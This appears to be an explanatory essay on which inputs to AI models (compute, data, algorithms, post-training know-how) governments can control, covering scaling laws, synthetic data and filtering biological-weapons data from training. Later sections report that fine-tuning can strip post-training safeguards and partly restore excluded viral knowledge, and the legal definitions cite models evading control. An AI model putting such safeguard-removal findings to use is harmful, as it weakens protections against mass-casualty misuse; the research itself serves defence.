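# Data, compute, algorithms or know-how: which controls track who can build dangerous AI

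## What inputs go into a capable AI model, and what makes one controllable?

AI governance consists of the laws, policies and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these abilities could help people cause mass harm. Governments can respond by regulating how people use finished models or by restricting the inputs developers need to build them.

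The case for restricting the inputs to AI models is mostly practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules on use alone would miss too much, because a single copy of a model runs on few chips and is hard to find, and because thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. So far governments have mostly restricted computing power, through export controls on chips and laws that apply above a set amount of training computation. Whether that choice still makes sense depends on what goes into a model and who is trying to get one.

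### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes model development as a series of stages that require different inputs.

Developers begin by collecting and filtering a very large body of text, code and images. In pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in this material from the tokens before it. Training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

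Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training software rewards success. The reward may be based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI's account of its own model, describes how the company trained separate specialist versions for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each with fine-tuning followed by RL. The company then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

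Inference is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions. Each answer used to take little computation, but reasoning models now write out long intermediate steps first, which takes more computation and gives better results on hard problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during inference.

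All these stages compete for the same chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that figures for "training compute", the total computation spent on training a model, usually cover only the final pretraining run. They leave out failed attempts and much of what comes after that run.

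### The scaling law

Developers can estimate how well a pretraining run will go before they pay for it. The yardstick is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. If the model gives the real next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69; a certain and correct prediction would score zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses to a formula:

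L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the added loss from limited training. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to actual training runs. Because the two terms are added together, more of one resource cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. If D is fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b, however large the model is.

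A second rule gives the cost:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The six is approximate because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama-3 70B is about this scale, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* places its training compute just under 10^25 FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times the worked example. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

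For newer designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, N in the rule should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion on any one token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give a figure 33 times too high.

The two formulas show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. If C is fixed, a larger model must train on less text. Loss is lowest when one per cent more parameters would help as much as one per cent more data, or aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their training runs in three different ways and concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model roughly three times larger on roughly three times as much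 text. Earlier work, which developers had followed, recommended 5.5 times the size and only 1.8 times the text. To test their result, the researchers trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers now deliberately exceed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. A small model trained on far more data than the rule suggests is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter example above was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Such a model also runs on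 less hardware, which helps anyone who later obtains it.

The law has limits as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to smaller runs, forecast the losses of larger ones poorly, and did worse as the gap in compute widened. Loss is also an average over text, so it can fall smoothly while a model's ability at a particular task, such as finding a software flaw, stays flat and then jumps.

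### Four inputs and two ways around them

These formulas include only some of what a developer needs, and they leave out post-training entirely. Data appears as D, and compute as the product of N and D. Algorithms are reflected in the constants, because a better design or training method lets the same run reach a lower loss.

Data includes the text used for pretraining and the smaller, specialised sets of examples and tasks that developers use afterwards. Some of this data is now synthetic, meaning a model wrote or rewrote it. Compute is the work that chips do in training and inference. Algorithms are the methods, including the structure of the network and the procedure that updates its weights. A good algorithm can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. At its longest input length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that the company's previous model needed.

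Post-training know-how is the knowledge of which examples, tasks, rewards and software tools will turn a base model into a capable agent. Older accounts seldom list it as an input. Sastry and colleagues use the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, and treat human talent as a secondary input that all three require. Know-how is now worth counting separately because much recent progress has come from post-training.

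An actor can also skip most of this work by using the outputs or weights of someone else's model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities even from closed models. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it, and a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

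### What counts as dangerous

Here, a dangerous capability means an ability that could cause mass harm, chiefly help with biological weapons, cyberattack, or action outside human control. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, is more exact. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Information doesn't count if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form.

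The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report also finds it hard to judge how far material obstacles, such as getting the ingredients, still hold novices back. Because an attacker needs materials as well as technical help, controls on AI inputs limit only part of what an attack requires.

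### Five tests of a good lever

A lever is an input or activity that a government or company can restrict to limit who gains a capability. A chokepoint is a lever that few parties hold and that others cannot easily bypass. Sastry and colleagues propose four properties that make an input governable, and find that compute has all four.

To be controllable, an input should be detectable. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. But an owner could hide a data centre underground, and satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing.

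A controllable input should be excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. The holder of a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Ideas and files lack this property because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

A controllable input should be quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but they have no comparable unit for a researcher's skill. Citation counts, the closest measure, vary by field and favour older researchers.

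A controllable input should also come from few suppliers, as advanced chips do, so that a government can act through a handful of firms. The table shows Sastry and colleagues' ratings.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Supplied by few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
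| Post-training know-how (rated as "talent") | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These scores are judgements from early 2024, not measurements. The authors concede that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses a lot of compute, tilts the analysis towards compute. "Talent" is also an imperfect match for know-how, because an engineer's unwritten knowledge moves only when she does, but once she publishes it in a paper it spreads like any algorithm. The low scores for data suit web text, which anyone can collect, better than a dataset that a single laboratory keeps private.

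*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which discusses the same four properties, warns that high scores also have a drawback, because states and large companies will tend to take exclusive control of a resource that is so easy to measure and withhold.

The four tests don't establish whether an input has much to do with danger, so a fifth must check whether it predicts capability. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a separate argument and think compute passes, since developers have kept buying more of it and getting better models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* is more cautious. It proposes training compute as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, partly because some specialised biology models need very little of it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the idea that the most compute-intensive models drive risk outdated, and proposes that regulators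 look at data and models in combination.

Part of this disagreement comes from conflating two questions: whether compute predicts what a model can do, and whether an actor's own compute predicts what that actor can do. A student model may owe its abilities to an enormous training run that somebody else paid for. Compute was essential in that case, but the model's current owner needed hardly any.

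### Three actors

What makes an input controllable depends on who the actor is. The first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to copy, so it has to bring together all four inputs, at great expense. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, while Google DeepMind used 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, but few organisations operate near this scale. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years.

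A rival that follows the leader by some months already knows that the capability is possible, and it can read published methods, hire experienced people and study the leader's outputs. It usually still pretrains its own model. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates from reasoning benchmarks that its model trails the frontier by about three to six months. Pretraining that model took about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. The comparison is rough because the DeepSeek figure omits post-training and experiments, but it suggests that a follower can stay fairly close with much less compute. Whether a lag of a few months is worth much depends on what defenders do with the time. California's legislators also wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

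A small group, which might be a criminal gang, a terrorist cell or a single person with some technical skill, does no pretraining. It pays for access to someone else's model or downloads one, and perhaps fine-tunes it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which people can rent. Limits on large chip clusters barely affect such a group directly, though they may delay the release of a model it can use.

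## Has the supply of text stopped limiting AI progress?

Public text is the easiest of the four inputs to obtain, but for several years many researchers expected a shortage of it to hold back the whole field. Developers' use of text was growing much faster than people were writing it, so they would eventually have used all of it. A company with a large private archive would then have controlled an input that other developers needed. Developers have since found several ways to train better models without more human writing, but each depends on some other input.

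### The forecast

The best-known forecast comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2022 expected developers to run out of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, gave a later date, partly because filtered web pages had proved to train models about as well as hand-picked collections. They started from an estimate of roughly 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, subtracted text too poor to be useful, and added an allowance for reusing text in training. That left about 300 trillion usable tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

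The formulas from the previous section can be used to calculate how much compute it would take to train on a stock of this size. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12), or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 54 times the compute of Grok 4, or two and a half years of growth at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates. At 200 tokens per parameter, which is closer to what some developers now use, the same stock would be enough for only 1.5 trillion parameters and 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a level that growth at the same rate would reach in about a year. Training smaller models on more text has therefore brought the expected shortage forward.

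By the end of 2024, the shortage of text had become a common explanation for disappointing pretraining results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. The scaling law suggests a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent b at 0.28, so ten times as much text removes a little under half of the loss that comes from limited training data. Each further gain needs far more text than the one before it, so progress would slow well before the text ran out.

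### Training on the same text again

A developer that runs short of new text can go over the old text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what the extra passes are worth. They trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and varied how often each one repeated its text. They then replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

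D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D' is close to the total number of tokens processed, so a repeat is nearly as good as new text. As R grows, D' levels off at about 16 times U. Four passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes over new text, and forty are worth about 15. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for a few repeats, so this result is not a reason to multiply it again.

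Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when text is fixed, in their case at only 200 million tokens, and compute is unlimited. Ordinary recipes soon overfitted, which means that the model memorised its training text and got worse at predicting anything else. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and makes memorising harder, fixed this. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. With all of this combined, Kim and colleagues estimate that a developer with unlimited compute could match the baseline recipe with 5.17 times less text. Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single model, an eighth of the size, to imitate the group. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

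DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is 165,000 times larger than theirs. Their fitted curves suggest that the saving persists with more text, but nobody has published a test near that scale. Even with a smaller saving, a developer with spare chips could use them to make up for missing text.

### Rewriting text with a model

Instead of training a model on the same text repeatedly, a developer can have a model rewrite each document, for example as questions and answers or as a textbook passage, so that the same facts appear in new words. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared the two methods while building its open-weight model Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025). A model trained ten times on a set of Wikipedia-style text scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score was 27.4% with one rewrite of the text used ten times, and 28.9% with ten different rewrites used once each. Moonshot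 rewrote each document in its large collections at most twice.

The most detailed public account of the method is *BeyondWeb*, from Datology AI, a company that sells data curation. Datology used language models to reformat good web documents, change their style and pack their information more densely. It trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the largest on 180 billion tokens, and scored them on 14 benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7%, 7.1 points above a model trained on RedPajama, an open collection of lightly filtered web text. It needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the score the RedPajama model reached after 180 billion, a speedup of 7.7 times. Against Nemotron-Synth, a strong public set of rewritten text from Nvidia, the speedup was 2.7 times.

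The smaller number is the better measure of what good rewriting adds. Datology AI rewrote a carefully selected part of another web collection, while RedPajama had received very little selection, so the 7.7 also includes the benefit of choosing good documents. The company also has an interest in reporting large speedups, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Still, its gains over Nemotron-Synth did not shrink between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Datology AI lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rewritten text or benefiting from it.

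In the same experiments, text that a model generated by continuing existing web documents helped little more than repeating the originals would have. Rewriting in a single style worked well early in training and then stopped helping, while a mixture of styles kept working. Quality rose as the rewriting model grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but had nearly levelled off by 8 billion. Models that were better in general were not reliably better at rewriting. The facts are already in the source document, so the rewriter needs to understand and rearrange them, which a small model can do.

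Rewriting a document can make its facts easier to learn, but it cannot add a fact that neither the document nor the rewriting model contains.

### Model collapse

A well-known danger of training models on text from other models is that their output can get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement for the whole dataset. They fine-tuned the next model on that replacement, had it write another, and so on. Quality fell from one generation to the next. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

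The cause is partly statistical. Any finite sample leaves out some rare words, facts and phrases. A model that learns from the sample gives them too little probability, so its own output contains even fewer of them, and they disappear after several rounds of training on model output. Each model's errors also become part of the next model's training data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that this design discards the real data after the first round, which no developer has reason to do. They trained small language models on short stories and found that the loss rose with every generation when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when they added it to everything collected so far. They found the same contrast in models that generate images and molecules.

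In a simple linear model, keeping earlier data provably limits the error from repeated training on model output. If each round's data replaces the last, the test error after n rounds is n times the error after the first, so it grows without limit. If data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/n². The total error is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... times the first round's error, and that sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves seen only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data in the mix.

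Accumulation requires each generation to train on more text than the one before, and the experiments were tiny. But current practice is safer than either regime in one respect, because a rewriter starts from a real document every time, so the next model is not learning from a chain of copies. A careless developer could still run into collapse, but it does not put a general limit on synthetic data.

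### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers can also do without a source document if they can check answers. During RL, software can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run tests on a program the model writes. Developers can also save the correct solutions as training text for the next model. The supply of this text depends on the number of good problems and the compute available for attempting them.

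In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained a pretrained model by RL on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed the human-written problems as well. One model invented small programming tasks and solved them, while a program interpreter checked that each task was valid and each answer right. The model received the highest reward for inventing tasks that it could solve only occasionally. It did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. In both cases, though, the starting model had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

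The gains seem largest where developers have built training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time that reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent RL training has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, checkable tasks have eased the shortage of text least in subjects where checking an answer takes an expert or an experiment.

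### OpenAI's loss record

Developers have substitutes for new human text, but small experiments cannot show whether these substitutes work at the frontier. Some evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as part of a proposal for shared safety limits. Companies had rarely released such figures before.

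The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss described in the previous section. OpenAI averaged it over a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability on the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. According to the same summary, Pachocki observed that the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

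Loss did not fall at a steady rate. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The first line also averages over a pause. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, but Zvi Mowshowitz observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later.

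A shortage of text would have produced a pause like that one. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date matches the bend in METR's fit. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the ordinary improvements that had accumulated, and then did larger runs on chips it had not previously been able to use.

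Anthropic's figures fit this reading fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the levels. Both could draw on much the same public web, yet only OpenAI stalled, which points to a problem inside OpenAI more than to a lack of text.

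Several people have questioned the measurement itself:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the record may not correct for this. A tokenizer that packs more characters into each token makes each one harder to predict, so the later models may look worse than they are. That could exaggerate the pause, but it would not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizer again.
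- The test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.
- The test set is all code, and recent models have trained on more code than older ones. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked whether this matters by measuring the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures rose and fell closely together. This makes the objection weaker, though OpenAI's own models could behave differently.

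Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns from RL. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. So RL on checkable tasks raised ability during years when better pretraining, at least at OpenAI, did not. In 2026, by contrast, the loss curve bends, but Techkoll notes that two broad capability indexes show no matching bend.

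A shortage of text was not what held OpenAI back, whether 2026 brought a real acceleration driven by new methods or a recovery from the earlier pause. The record is not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from synthetic data, because a bigger model, a better algorithm and a better dataset all lower the same number.

### How much of the progress came from better data

Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies the data and the model independently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran one on public methods from 2019 to 2025. For each year they chose a public dataset and an open model recipe, meaning a network design with its training procedure and settings. They then trained combinations across the years, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 data or the reverse, at several compute budgets up to 10^19 FLOP.

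The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger web collection. The makers of recent collections like this one train a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model, and keep only those. Patel and Han compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would favour whichever training set resembled it. These scores are noisier than loss, so the researchers trained several copies from different random starting points.

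At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or nearly half every year. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. In a separate comparison at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

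At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText alone has more tokens than that. If Patel and Han's runs were near this ratio, the 2019 models did not run out of text, and the gain of 12.0 from "better data" came almost entirely from which text the later models were trained on. Some of the gain may also reflect a closer fit to the test, because recent curators choose their filters by looking at benchmark scores.

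There are good reasons to doubt that the same split holds for frontier models, and Patel and Han give most of them. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot when poor text is removed, while a large model can learn from both poor and good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on the remainder dozens of times, which works worse than one pass over a larger collection that includes more poor text. The problem is more severe for frontier models, which developers may train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

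The experiment probably also underestimates the gains from better model design. Much research on model design has gone into making very large runs possible, such as by keeping training stable or saving memory. Such work gains nothing in a run that would have been stable anyway. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which a design that activates only part of the network for each token might save a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Patel and Han's largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. They also did not test synthetic data. They say that pretraining progress could stall if synthetic data doesn't extend the supply of text, though they see no particular reason to expect that.

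So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is a poor estimate for frontier laboratories. It is better evidence about small pretraining runs, where it suggests that a developer with little compute gains more from today's public datasets than from today's public model designs.

### What a developer needs instead of more text

The amount of human-written text no longer firmly limits AI progress, at least in general language, mathematics and programming. A developer that wants more text than people have written needs compute, a model to write it, and people or software that can tell which results are worth keeping.

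Rewriting text takes a modest amount of compute. At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model that read 10 trillion tokens and wrote 10 trillion more would need about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 20%. Rewriting takes more chip time than these figures suggest, because chips run less efficiently when they write text one token at a time, but a company with enough chips for the pretraining run also has enough for the rewriting. Checkable tasks take more compute per useful example, since the model may fail many times before it produces one correct solution. Restrictions on chips therefore also affect the production of synthetic data.

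A small open-weight model is strong enough to rewrite existing text for training, and a follower can skip that step by downloading Nemotron-Synth, a public dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens. Hard problems with long solutions require a stronger model, because a model that almost never solves them produces almost nothing to learn from. For these problems, the first developer to reach a capability can rely only on its own best model, while a rival may be able to train on that developer's outputs. A small group that does no pretraining needs neither the synthetic text nor a model to write it.

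Selection is the hardest of the three to count or restrict. It consists of filters, prompts, mixing proportions and a sense of which experiments to run, and companies keep much of it private. But every dataset in Patel and Han's comparison was public, so much of the skill has already spread through finished datasets. Developers may also be able to replace part of the skill with compute. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like things an automated researcher could find by training on different mixtures and keeping the best one.

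## Does control of specialised data still limit biological and cyberattack capabilities?

Developers now have enough general text, but a model may still lack specific facts that a dangerous task requires, such as unpublished measurements. Whoever holds those measurements might therefore control whether a model can do the task, even when the rest of the training data is free to download.

### Why biology depends on scarce data

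Language models can help with biology by answering questions, using what they learned from papers, textbooks and forum posts. Biological models instead train directly on DNA, proteins or laboratory results, and predict things such as whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), biological models will probably keep needing large datasets, because scientists can't yet write down the underlying rules. A summary of that report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

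Data on how changes to a virus affect its behaviour is scarce because software can't check a claim about a virus the way it checks a program. Somebody has to run an experiment, which takes a laboratory, trained staff and often weeks of work.

### Removing hazardous text from a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough public test of a data control on a language model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

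The filter worked in two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list, and in the second a small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to drop. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about one in twelve of all documents. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

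To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. Models can often guess the answers from the form of the options (choosing the longest gets 46% right), so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

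The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, by training a model to refuse or by disrupting how it handles certain topics, and a few hundred steps of further training can normally undo them. The filtered models resisted relearning for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards lasted. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles broke those safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is probably because post-training mostly hides knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model never acquired it.

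O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, and note that the question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly hazardous material would presumably cost more, though nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

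The filtered models still did well on the same sort of question when given a research abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. This matters more when the facts are scattered across hundreds of papers that a novice couldn't connect than when a person could easily find the information without the model. Adding one of the post-training safeguards made the filtered models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood every attack tested.

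A company that keeps its model private could make use of the same weakness by training the model without the hazardous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and letting only vetted scientists connect the two.

The experiment also used small models. Training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, estimated as six times its parameters times its training tokens, which is some 22,000 times less than Grok 4. A far larger model might infer some of the removed facts from the biology left in its training data, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale. Several frontier developers have said that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

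### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

Evo 2 is a biological model from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and several partners. It learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say that because they intended to publish the model's weights, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

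In its developers' own tests, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned, and the sequences it generated for such proteins were essentially random. It could still do useful work, such as judging whether mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, were harmful. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also left out viral data, and its performance on virus tests dropped noticeably.

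Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get round the exclusion, and later tests partly confirmed this. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the released model already contained some information relevant to the missing viruses. The paper concluded that filtering was not enough by itself. Its tests measured predictions about viruses, which are still several steps away from designing a working one.

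The data exclusion in Evo 2 thus seems less effective than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two experiments measured different things. A language model needs specific facts to answer a specific question, and it can't easily derive them from other text. Viruses depend on the cells they infect, and their genomes share many patterns with other genomes, so a DNA model may learn much about viruses from those.

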